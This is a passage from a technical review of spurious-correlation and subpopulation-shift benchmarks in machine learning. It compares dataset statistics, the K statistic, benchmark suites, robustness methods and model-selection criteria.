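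The blurred photographs showed that the size of an example's group matters relative to groups with the same attribute value but different labels. Among hypotheses with a negation word, contradictions outnumber entailments 7.3 to 1. The three classes are almost equally large, so this whole imbalance comes from the association between negation and label. MultiNLI thus contains a real spurious correlation that affects a small part of the data. Entailment with negation is the smallest group, but standard models tend to do worst on neutral examples with negation words, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*.

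### Correlation strength and rare categories

The same problem arises whenever a label or an attribute value is rare. An alternative measure is the odds ratio, the odds of a label given one attribute value divided by its odds given the other. It stays the same if one label becomes rarer but the attribute's frequency within each label does not change. For Waterbirds, it is (3,498 × 1,057) / (184 × 56), or about 359.

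| Dataset | Normalized mutual information | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 359 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.13 | 81 |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 15 |
| MultiNLI, contradiction against the rest | 0.04 | 7 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | About 6 |

CXRMultisite combines X-rays from two hospitals' collections, with 90% of the pneumonia patients from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other, which gives an odds ratio of 9 × 9, or 81. MetaShift's odds ratio, calculated from its group sizes and attribute shares, is about 6. The two datasets have the same normalized mutual information because pneumonia appears in under 2% of the CXRMultisite images, so the hospital gives little information about the label on average.

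The correlation in MultiNLI, measured by odds ratio, is about as strong as the one in MetaShift, which, unlike MultiNLI, is marked for spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues also report Cramér's V, a measure derived from the chi-squared test. MultiNLI's value (0.25) is between those of MetaShift (0.41) and NICO++ (0.20), and not far below CelebA's (0.31). Whether MultiNLI counts as a test of spurious correlation therefore depends partly on the measure.

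### What CelebA, NICO++ and MetaShift contain

CelebA is best known for the correlation between blond hair and sex, but its classes are more uneven than those of Waterbirds. Only 15% of its training images show blond people. There are 48 non-blond men for every blond man. This ratio is the product of two factors, 5.7 for the class proportions and 8.4 for the association between hair colour and sex. For waterbirds on land, the factors were 3.3 and 19.

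This difference shows up when a method balances only the labels. Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that, without attribute annotations, reweighting by class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 69.6% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 71.9% on Waterbirds. A method can therefore do better on CelebA without addressing the correlation between the label and sex.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) instead describes CelebA as a dataset for studying attribute imbalance. The counts give little support for that description, because although blond men are rare, 42% of the training images show men and 58% show women. By contrast, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes both Waterbirds and CelebA as having strong class imbalance and a spurious correlation, which fits the measures above.

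NICO++ has marks for attribute and class imbalance even though its entropies are close to 1. With 60 classes, moderate differences in class size lower normalized entropy only slightly. The gap between the largest and smallest class is 3% of the training set, while an even split would give each class 1.7%. Combinations of class and context are much more uneven, and some have no training images. Neither entropy measures this, because each is computed from class or context alone. Researchers have to modify NICO++ before using it to test spurious correlation, as *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* does.

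MetaShift is the only dataset marked for spurious correlation alone. Cats appear more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors, while both animals and both settings are nearly balanced overall. It therefore isolates the effect of a correlation better than the other eleven datasets, but the correlation is mild. Its largest group is only four times the size of its smallest, compared with 62 times in Waterbirds, and ERM reaches 82.1% accuracy on its worst group.

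The type of shift a dataset tests can also depend on how its attribute is defined. Yang and colleagues distinguish eight identities in CivilComments and find that identity has a correlation of only 0.02 with toxicity. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses a single yes-or-no attribute, whether a comment mentions any of these identities. Toxic comments mention them more often, so the paper treats the dataset as a spurious-correlation problem with four groups.

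Waterbirds comes in slightly different versions. The one that Holstege and colleagues use has 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water in the training set, which barely changes the measures. Its validation set differs more, with 13 waterbirds on land instead of 133. With only 13 images, a single prediction changes the group's accuracy by almost eight percentage points, so worst-group accuracy would be a poor guide for choosing a model.

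### What counts cannot show

All these measures use the labels and attribute annotations but not the inputs. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with random noise would leave them unchanged, even though a model could no longer use the background. Yang and colleagues note this limitation but expect it to matter little for their datasets, because words and image backgrounds should be easy to recognize.

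*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) argues that the effect of a spurious correlation depends on how strongly the attribute correlates with the label and how easily the model can learn each of them. Group counts describe only the strength of the correlation. A model that sees only greyscale images, for example, cannot use a correlation between digits and colours, however strong it is.

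They also made two datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so all count-based measures are identical. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds with urban and rural scenes. In Animals vs. Plants, the task is to classify a photograph as showing an animal or a plant, and the attribute is whether the picture comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier on the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 could not predict the continent better than chance but could tell animals from plants well. The attribute is therefore of little use to the model, even though the normalized mutual information is 0.67.

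### The K statistic

To include the two kinds of difficulty, Bell and colleagues compare two trained models. One is an ordinary ERM model, which is free to use the correlation. The other has the same architecture and training settings but a reweighted loss, in which an example with label $y_i$ and attribute $a_i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{N}{N_{a_i,y_i}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and $N_{a_i,y_i}$ the size of the example's group. Every group then has the same total weight, so relying on the correlation no longer pays off in training. The statistic $K$ is the log ratio of the likelihoods that the two models give to the true labels of the worst test group:

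$$K = \log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

WG stands for the worst group, $M_{\text{RW}}$ for the reweighted model and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ for the ordinary one. $K$ is positive if the reweighted model assigns a higher probability to the worst group's true labels than the ordinary model does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. A value near zero means reweighting makes little difference.

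The formula does not include an average, but the published values make sense only as averages per example. The smaller groups in the Waterbirds test set have 642 images each, so a total log ratio of 1.32 would be only 0.002 per image, which would make the two models practically the same. As an average with natural logarithms, 1.32 would mean, for example, that the probability of an image's true label rises from 0.20 under ERM to 0.75 after reweighting.

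Bell and colleagues checked the statistic on altered datasets:

- **Correlation:** $K$ rose as they strengthened the association between label and attribute in Waterbirds and CelebA.
- **Background noise:** $K$ fell as they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds, which made the attribute harder to read. Plain grey backgrounds had the same effect as full noise. When label and background were uncorrelated to begin with, noise did not lower $K$.
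- **Noise on the birds:** $K$ rose, because the label became harder to learn and the background relatively more useful.
- **Wrong annotations:** $K$ became worse at detecting the correlation as they flipped more of the attribute annotations, since the reweighting then used the wrong groups.

Neither kind of image noise changed the mutual information between label and attribute. The values of $K$ were also fairly stable across training choices. Values computed with group DRO instead of the reweighted model correlated at 0.97 with the originals, and changing the learning rate or batch size gave correlations above 0.9.

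The next table lists $K$ alongside two of the count-based measures. $K$ is computed with BERT for the text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI, and with ResNet-50 for the others. Bell and colleagues caution against comparing $K$ between the two architectures.

| Dataset | K | Correlation | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | Below 0.001 | 0.47 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
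| Citybirds | 1.32 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | – | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

Waterbirds, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants have identical counts, but $K$ is 1.32 for both bird datasets and 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants. This is the clearest case of a difference that appears in $K$ but not in the counts.

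Low values of $K$ are harder to interpret. The only groups in ImageNetBG are its classes, which are equally large, so reweighting changes nothing and $K$ must be close to zero whether or not the model relies on backgrounds. In NICO++, reweighting cannot help the groups that are missing from training, and it gives images from very small groups up to hundreds of times the weight of images from the largest group. These uneven weights may make the reweighted model worse and explain the negative $K$.

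MultiNLI's negative value also doesn't show its correlation is harmless. With group annotations, Yang and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 66.8% from ERM, 68.8% from reweighting and 76.0% from group DRO. Reweighting may be a weak remedy on this dataset. It can also raise accuracy while lowering the likelihood, if the model is more confident in its remaining errors.

### K on CheXpert and the role of class imbalance

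CheXpert does not fit the interpretation of $K$ as difficulty due to spurious correlation. Its $K$ is 1.35, slightly above that of Waterbirds, even though its attribute, the combination of race and sex, is almost independent of whether an X-ray shows a finding.

A likely reason is that reweighting by group also balances the classes. If all groups have the same total weight and every label occurs with every attribute value, the labels have equal total weights too. The reweighted model therefore differs from ERM in both group balance and class balance, and we can't tell from $K$ which of them helped the worst group. This is an inference from the formula and published scores. Bell and colleagues changed the correlation, the noise and the annotations in their checks, but did not isolate class proportions.

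The blurred photographs, in which a bird's shape is right 80% of the time, make the problem concrete. Under the 95% spurious correlation, take a waterbird on land whose shape is right. The best classifier for the training mix gives its true label a probability of 0.174, and equal group weights raise this to 0.80, for a log ratio of 1.53. For the 20% of birds with a misleading shape, the probability rises from 0.013 to 0.20, a log ratio of 2.73. The average is

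$$K = 0.8 \times 1.53 + 0.2 \times 2.73 \approx 1.77.$$

Under the 95% class imbalance, waterbirds have the same probabilities before and after reweighting, so $K$ is again 1.77, even though background and label are independent. Under attribute imbalance alone, reweighting changes nothing in this idealized example, and $K$ is zero.

About 90% of the CheXpert training images have the same label. With this class split and no correlation, the example gives a $K$ of 1.16, not far from the measured 1.35. The comparison is only illustrative, because a chest X-ray contains far more than one cue.

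The effect of class balancing on trained networks is consistent with this explanation. Without any attribute annotations, Yang and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 73.7% by reweighting the classes. Bell and colleagues, who reweighted by group, got 73.95%. Knowing the patients' race and sex thus added almost nothing. (ERM scored 59.2% in another experiment by Yang and colleagues, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the two reweighted scores are still nearly equal.)

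The other datasets from SubpopBench fit the same pattern. The four with a class entropy below 0.8 have a $K$ of at least 1.00, and the four with a class entropy of 0.98 or more have a $K$ of at most 0.18. $K$ follows the correlation column much less closely. There are only eight datasets, and they differ in many other ways, so the pattern alone would be weak evidence.

Class imbalance does not always produce a high $K$. Animals vs. Plants has the same class split as Waterbirds, but its $K$ is only 0.22. This may be because the task is easy, since class proportions matter less when the core features almost determine the label. If the single cue in the bird example were right 95% of the time, a 77% to 23% class split without any usable correlation would give a $K$ of only 0.16. By the same reasoning, most of Waterbirds' $K$ of 1.32 probably comes from its backgrounds, especially since Bell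 and colleagues lowered it by adding noise to the backgrounds.

Comparing the group-reweighted model with a label-reweighted model, instead of with ERM, would help separate the two effects because it would remove the benefit of balancing the classes from the comparison. In the bird example, the statistic would still be 1.77 under spurious correlation but would fall to zero under class imbalance.

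## How benchmark suites compare methods

A method's score on a dataset also depends on how researchers trained and tuned it. On Waterbirds, group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 78.6% in SubpopBench but 85.7% in SpuCo, another suite, although both suites start from a pretrained network. Benchmark suites make scores easier to compare by running many methods in the same code, on the same data and under the same tuning rules. The tuning rules differ between suites, and some affect which methods do best.

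### Designs of the main suites

Two suites from 2023 focus on spurious correlations. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) uses only images generated by a text-to-image model. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang et al., 2023) introduces SpuCo, a Python package of methods and datasets. The table compares both suites with WILDS and SubpopBench, and its method counts include ERM.

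| | WILDS (2020) | SubpopBench (2023) | Spawrious (2023) | SpuCo (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 10 | 12 | 6 versions of one dataset | 3 |
| Shifts | Domain generalization, subpopulation shift or both | All four types | Spurious correlation, with test combinations missing from training | Spurious correlation |
| Origin of the shift | Natural | Natural in some datasets, constructed in others | Constructed | Constructed |
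| Methods | 4 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Tuning | Default settings supplied | 16 random trials per method | 20 random trials for ERM, 10 more for each other method | On validation data with group labels |
| Main score | Average or worst-domain, depending on the dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the test combinations | Worst-group accuracy |

*WILDS v1.0 Release* (Sagawa, 2020) announced the first version of WILDS, with seven datasets and example scripts for three methods. Yang and colleagues count four methods on five datasets in the later WILDS paper, and five is also the number of WILDS datasets that involve subpopulation shift. WILDS also has public leaderboards for its datasets.

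The natural shifts in WILDS are realistic but hard to vary. In a constructed dataset, researchers can change one property at a time. SpuCoMNIST, one of the SpuCo datasets, sorts handwritten digits into five classes, and 99.5% of the training images in each class have a coloured patch typical of that class. With a large patch, worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with ERM and 76.8% with group balancing. With a small patch, ERM reached 97.0%, and none of the three methods compared with it did better. Group sizes were the same both times, so the difference came from how easily the network could learn the colour.

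SpuCoMNIST also shows how sensitive these methods are to wrong labels. When Joshi and colleagues changed one label in a thousand, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 74.8% to 56.9%. A mislabelled digit keeps the colour of its old class, so it usually ends up in a minority group of its new class. Minority groups make up 0.5% of each class, so about one in six of their images is then mislabelled.

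SpuCoAnimals, from the same suite, uses real ImageNet photographs, selected to control the group sizes. It has 42,000 training images of waterbirds, landbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The birds' backgrounds are water or land, the dogs' are indoors or outdoors, and each class has 20 images with its usual background for every one with the other. CLIP labeled the backgrounds, so some group labels may be wrong. Each minority group has only 25 validation images, so one image changes that group's accuracy by four percentage points.

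For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues wrote prompts that combine a dog breed with a background, a time of day and sometimes a fur colour or pose. A second model captioned the generated pictures, and they discarded any whose caption lacked key words such as "dog". They set the difficulty levels by how well an ERM classifier did on candidate combinations of breed and background, so the hard versions are hard for ERM by design. This may put ERM at a disadvantage against other methods.

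### The methods that recur

Many of the methods either change how much each training example counts or retrain the last layer. Others mix examples or penalize differences between domains.

| Method | Mechanism | Where it uses group annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Draws examples from small groups more often | Training set |
| Reweighting | Multiplies each example's loss by a factor that is larger for smaller groups | Training set |
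| Group DRO | Raises the weight of groups with high loss during training | Training set |
| JTT (Just Train Twice) | Trains a first model, then trains a second with more weight on the first one's errors | Only for tuning |
| LISA | Blends pairs of examples that share a label but not an attribute value, or the reverse | Training set |
| CRT (classifier retraining) | Trains normally, freezes the features and retrains the last layer on balanced training data | Optional, since it can balance by class |
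| DFR (deep feature reweighting) | Does the same with balanced held-out data | Validation set |
| IRM (invariant risk minimization) | Penalizes features that call for different classifiers in different domains | Training set |

**Group DRO** differs from reweighting in that its weights keep changing. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, each step multiplies a group's weight $q_g$ by a factor that grows with its current loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

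$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \hat{R}_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta \hat{R}_{g'}}}.$$

SubpopBench sets the step size $\eta$ to 0.01 by default. If one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other group's grows by about 1% per step, or by a factor of 2.7 over a hundred steps.

Joshi and colleagues found that drawing equal numbers of images from each group worked better than group DRO on Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals. Their version of group DRO also uses balanced batches, which repeat the few minority images many times. They argue that the network fits these images early, so the loss on them drops and group DRO shifts weight back to the majority groups, where the background predicts the label.

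JTT relies on the first model making most of its errors on minority groups. If the background is hard to learn, the first model also misclassifies majority examples. On the version of SpuCoMNIST where the patch varied most, JTT averaged 32.5% accuracy on the worst group (standard deviation 43.7 points), compared with 86.4% for ERM.

**IRM** needs at least two training domains, such as two hospitals. It adds a penalty to the loss $\hat{R}_e$ in each domain $e$:

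$$\sum_e \hat{R}_e(f) + \lambda \sum_e \left(\left.\frac{\partial \hat{R}_e(w f)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

Here $w$ is a number that multiplies the model's output scores. The penalty is above zero if changing $w$ would lower the loss in some domain, because a different classifier would then work better in that domain. This happens, for example, when a background predicts the label well in one domain and poorly in another.

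CORAL and MMD, two related methods, instead penalize differences between domains in the distribution of features. This penalty can remove useful information when a label is more common in one domain than in another, because the distribution of good features should then differ too. Spawrious avoids this problem because every breed is equally common in both of its training domains, which may help explain why CORAL had the highest average there with a ResNet-50.

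Benchmarks can also use the same method name for different procedures. In Spawrious, group DRO compares losses between two training domains. In the one-to-one versions, 97% of the dogs in one domain and 87% in the other have their breed's usual background. Because both domains consist mostly of dogs on usual backgrounds, group DRO cannot single out the images with unusual backgrounds, which it can do in Waterbirds.

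### Tuning budgets

SubpopBench and Spawrious both adapted their tuning procedure from DomainBed, a suite of seven domain-generalization datasets by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. DomainBed draws hyperparameters at random from a fixed range for each method, then chooses among the trained models by their scores on validation data.

In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues ran 16 random trials for each method on each dataset. They chose the best settings by worst-group accuracy, or by worst-class accuracy when the validation attributes were unknown, and trained again with three random seeds to report a mean and standard deviation. With 20 methods, 12 datasets and up to three levels of attribute availability, they trained over 10,000 models. They used pretrained ResNet-50s for images, except on Living17, where training started from scratch. For text they used pretrained BERTs, except for the clinical notes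 in MIMICNotes, where they used a small three-layer network.

When every method gets sixteen trials, the search covers ERM's hyperparameter range far more densely than IRM's. For images, ERM has two hyperparameters to tune, the learning rate and the batch size. JTT also needs the length of the first stage and the extra weight on the examples that stage misclassifies. IRM also needs its penalty strength $\lambda$, which ranges from 0.1 to 100,000, and the point in training at which the penalty takes full effect.

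Lynch and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay on ERM, then ran 10 more trials for each of the more complicated methods to tune its own hyperparameters. They did this on only two of the six versions of Spawrious and reused the settings on the other four. They chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. All methods reached 98% to 99% on data with the training mix, so this score can hardly distinguish settings that lead to very different results on the test combinations.

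### Training with and without attributes

Group annotations are expensive, and many real datasets lack them. SubpopBench therefore has three settings: attributes known in both the training and validation sets, only in the validation set, or in neither. Yang and colleagues report their main results for the last setting, which they consider the most realistic.

Without attributes, the only groups left are the classes, so group reweighting becomes class reweighting and group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst class. LISA can no longer choose pairs by attribute, so it becomes Mixup, an older method that blends randomly chosen examples and their labels. The two methods have identical scores and standard deviations on all 12 datasets in this setting.

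The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods when attributes are known in neither set and when they are known in both.

| Method | Waterbirds, neither | Waterbirds, both | CelebA, neither | CelebA, both | CivilComments, neither | CivilComments, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 62.6% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 78.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
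| LISA | 77.5% | 88.7% | 57.8% | 86.5% | 65.8% | 73.7% |
| Reweighting | 71.9% | 86.9% | 69.6% | 89.7% | 59.3% | 72.5% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 78.6% | 68.3% | 89.0% | 61.5% | 70.6% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 72.0% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 51.0% | 64.3% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 79.7% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 91.0% | 73.7% | 90.4% | 64.4% | 69.6% |

The scores with known attributes are best cases, because Yang and colleagues chose those models by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The gains in the table therefore combine the effects of better training and better selection. ERM and JTT don't use attributes in training, so their gains come from selection alone. On CelebA, ERM gained 5.0 points and JTT gained 21.7, though JTT's three runs varied widely. Mixup serves as a control for LISA. The same change in selection did not improve Mixup's score on CelebA, while LISA gained 28.7 points,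 so almost all of LISA's gain must come from choosing the pairs by attribute.

DFR reached 89.0% on Waterbirds without attributes, while CRT, which also retrains the last layer, reached only 76.3%. The gap probably comes from the data used for retraining. CRT uses the training set, where most birds appear on their usual background. DFR uses the validation set, where half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, so balancing the classes also balances all four groups. DFR therefore benefits from the group information used to build the dataset, even though it uses no attribute annotations. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, and DFR lost 16.7 points there without attributes.

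### Choosing a model without attributes

Worst-group accuracy usually changes during training, so the choice of stopping point matters. Yang and colleagues compared 14 criteria for choosing it using validation data without attributes. For each trained model, they measured worst-group accuracy on the test set at the stopping point chosen by each criterion. They compared these results with an oracle, the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set.

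Choosing the stopping point by worst-class accuracy led to an average loss of 2.4 points, the smallest of any criterion. Choosing by balanced accuracy, the average of the class accuracies, lost 3.4 points, and choosing by overall accuracy lost 10.2. The largest loss, 17.9 points, came from choosing by lowest calibration error, a measure of how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy.

The next table gives each dataset's drop in percentage points and its class entropy from the previous section. Class entropy is lower when class sizes are more uneven.

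| Dataset | Class entropy | Cost by overall accuracy | Cost by worst-class accuracy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.47 | 30.9 | 0.4 | 30.5 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.45 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 19.8 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 18.6 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| CivilComments | 0.67 | 13.7 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Living17 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| MultiNLI | 0.99 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
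| NICO++ | 0.98 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.12 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| MetaShift | 0.99 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| ImageNetBG | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Every dataset with uneven classes except CXRMultisite gains more than the datasets with nearly even classes. The paper's main text shows six datasets, including the four with the largest gains. The average losses on those six are 1.8 and 15.0 points. On the other six, they are 2.9 and 5.3 points, so the advantage of worst-class accuracy is much smaller.

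To see why the criterion works, write the accuracy on class $y$ as a weighted average over its groups:

$$\text{Acc}_y = \sum_a P(a \mid y)\,\text{Acc}_{y,a}.$$

A group's accuracy has weight $P(a \mid y)$ in the accuracy of its class but only $P(y, a) = P(a \mid y)\,P(y)$ in overall accuracy. The ratio between the two weights is larger for rarer classes. In CelebA's training set, blond men are in 0.9% of all portraits but 5.7% of portraits of blond people. If the validation set has similar proportions, accuracy on blond men counts nearly seven times as much in the accuracy of the blond class as in overall accuracy.

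The worst-class score also ignores improvements in a common class that the model already classifies well. On CheXpert, where one label dominates, a model can raise its overall accuracy by predicting that label more often, but this lowers accuracy in every group with the other label. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy prevents this. The attribute in CheXpert is almost unrelated to the label, and the remaining loss of 0.4 points suggests that the worst class is a good proxy for the worst group there.

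Worst-class accuracy is less informative when the worst group is a small part of its class. In CXRMultisite, most pneumonia patients come from one hospital, so the other hospital's patients barely affect the class score. Random splits would leave only about 34 images from the smallest group in the validation set and 68 in the test set. Part of the 6.9-point gap may therefore be noise, since oracle selection on the test set can favor a stopping point that happened to do well on those 68 images.

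### Balanced classes with a rare attribute

The criterion should fail when classes are balanced but attributes are not. Suppose two classes are equally common, and 5% of the examples in each have a rare attribute value. Two stopping points have the following accuracies, the same for both classes:

| | Common attribute value | Rare attribute value | Each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stopping point | 92% | 80% | 91.4% |
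| Later stopping point | 95% | 50% | 92.75% |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy picks the later point, where worst-group accuracy is 30 percentage points lower. Selecting by overall accuracy leads to the same choice, because overall accuracy equals the class accuracy here. No score computed from the class accuracies can show this drop.

MultiNLI comes close to this case, with balanced classes and few negation words. Its usual worst group, neutral examples with negation words, makes up 2.9% of the neutral class in training. Yet choosing the stopping point by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.9 points, whereas choosing by calibration error lowered it by 24.6 points. The stopping points therefore differed in quality, and those with high worst-class accuracy must have done fairly well on the worst group too. The failure is possible in principle, but it was small on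 this dataset.

The experiment also tested only part of model selection, because it varied only the stopping point within each training run. A related comparison in SubpopBench also covers the choice of hyperparameters. When training attributes were unknown, removing the validation attributes and selecting by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average. That average covers many methods and datasets, so the losses on some of them could still be large.

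### How well-tuned ERM compares

How much specialized methods improve on ERM varies by suite. Lynch and colleagues report that in DomainBed, ERM and the specialized methods performed about equally well on average after careful tuning. Koh and colleagues found that in WILDS, existing methods for distribution shift did not close the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data.

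In SubpopBench, ERM without attribute labels averages 59.9% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets. Of the 16 other methods, four score lower, three are within 0.2 points of ERM and nine are ahead by 3.7 to 6.3 points. DFR has the highest average at 66.2%. CheXpert accounts for much of these leads. Without it, DFR's lead falls from 6.3 to 3.8 points and group DRO's from 4.6 to 2.0. An average can also hide disagreement between datasets. Bell and colleagues found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another.

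Joshi and colleagues found ERM competitive on Waterbirds but not on their own dataset, SpuCoAnimals. With data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and early stopping, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 65.7% to 80.1%, close to JTT's 83.1% but below the 88.1% from group balancing. On SpuCoAnimals, ERM reached only 9.5%, compared with 49.1% for group balancing with augmentation.

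Pretraining may explain part of this contrast. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the SpuCoAnimals networks started from random weights. When the same researchers trained on Waterbirds from random weights, no method exceeded 51.9% accuracy on the worst group, about the same as guessing. Even balancing the groups did not help, because the dataset is too small to teach a new network to tell the birds apart. Waterbirds results therefore largely reflect how well each method uses features learned in pretraining.

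ERM's least favourable result is on Spawrious. With a ResNet-50, ERM averaged 70.2% accuracy over the benchmark's six versions, the lowest of the six methods and 7.3 points below CORAL. But this ranking is not very stable. MMD-AAE, which penalizes differences between the domains' feature distributions, was almost level with ERM on the ResNet-50 but came first on the smaller ResNet-18, where IRM was last.

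### Which suites are still in use

The latest update announced on the WILDS website is version 2.0, which added unlabelled data to eight datasets. The labelled data and scores stayed the same, so older results remain comparable. The SubpopBench website of Yang and colleagues now lists 13 datasets, one more than the paper. The package page for *SpuCo (Spurious Correlations Datasets and Benchmarks)*, from UCLA's BigML group, describes the project as under active development. Version 2.0.3 of the package includes SpuCoSun, a dataset that is not in the 2023 paper. SpuCoSun reverses the usual roles, so the scene is the label and a generated foreground object is the spurious feature. *Spawrious* appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

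Researchers also reuse the suites' published scores. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, copied several baseline scores from SubpopBench and followed its experimental settings. Their method, SCER, scored 91.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for group DRO in the copied results. This lead of 12.6 points would be 5.5 points against the group DRO score in SpuCo. Their main comparison on image datasets omits DFR, which scored 91.0% in the same SubpopBench setting. The copied scores come from models chosen using the test set, so readers need to know how SCER's models were chosen to judge whether the comparison is fair.

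Some newer benchmarks instead test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests these models on errors attributable to spurious correlations. The best model scored 37.9%.

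## Whether a method that helps with one shift helps with others

Two large studies reached different conclusions about whether robustness to one type of shift carries over to others. Yang and colleagues (2023) found that existing methods improved on ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly under attribute imbalance and not under attribute generalization. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the methods compared and the way they were scored. The first study mostly compares ways of rebalancing the data and scores them by worst-group accuracy. The second scores methods by average accuracy, and its most reliable gains came from pretraining and random changes to the training images.

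### Gains over ERM in SubpopBench

Without attribute annotations, worst-group accuracy averaged over the 12 SubpopBench datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 66.2% for DFR and 66.1% for CRT. DFR beat ERM by 34.1 points on CheXpert and 19.9 points on Waterbirds, but it did worse than ERM on six of the 12.

Yang and colleagues attribute such contrasts to the dominant type of shift in each dataset. The table uses their scores for individual datasets to check this. It lists gains over ERM in percentage points, starting with the datasets whose classes are most uneven. The last column shows the gain from the best of the 16 other methods on each dataset, which is optimistic because the best method is chosen by test score.

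| Dataset | Types marked | Class entropy | CRT | DFR | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 0.12 | +11.7 | +10.7 | +11.7 |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 0.45 | +3.0 | −0.2 | +3.6 |
| CheXpert | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 0.47 | +32.9 | +34.1 | +34.1 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.61 | +12.0 | +16.1 | +16.5 |
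| CivilComments | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 0.67 | +4.6 | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 0.78 | +7.2 | +19.9 | +19.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 0.97 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| NICO++ | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalization | 0.98 | −1.7 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 0.99 | +1.0 | −0.7 | +3.0 |
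| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 0.99 | −1.0 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | 1.00 | +1.4 | −2.4 | +1.4 |
| Living17 | Attribute generalization | 1.00 | +3.4 | −1.4 | +5.4 |

Large gains occur only where the classes are uneven. On the six datasets with a class entropy below 0.8, the best method gained 15.2 points on average, compared with 2.2 points on the other six. Of the four datasets marked for spurious correlation, three also have uneven classes, and their best gains range from 11.7 to 19.9 points. The fourth, MetaShift, has nearly even classes, and its best gain is 3.0 points. Attribute imbalance follows the same pattern. The best gain is 34.1 points on CheXpert, which also has class imbalance, but 0.4 on MultiNLI and 0.1 on MIMIC-CXR, neither of which does.

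The likely reason is that without attribute annotations, the methods can balance only the classes. If the classes are already the same size, this changes almost nothing, whatever the type of shift. Living17's classes are all the same size, so the gain of 5.4 points there must have another cause, such as the separate retraining of the last layer or a lucky choice of settings.

Uneven classes don't guarantee a large gain either. MIMICNotes and CheXpert have almost the same class entropy, but ERM already reached 80.4% on the worst group of MIMICNotes and only 41.7% on CheXpert.

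### How class balancing can help against a spurious correlation

Balancing the classes can help against a spurious correlation when the worst group belongs to a rare class. In CelebA, class proportions account for a factor of 5.7 in the ratio of 48 non-blond men to every blond man. Balancing the classes removes this factor, which is 45% of the total on a logarithmic scale:

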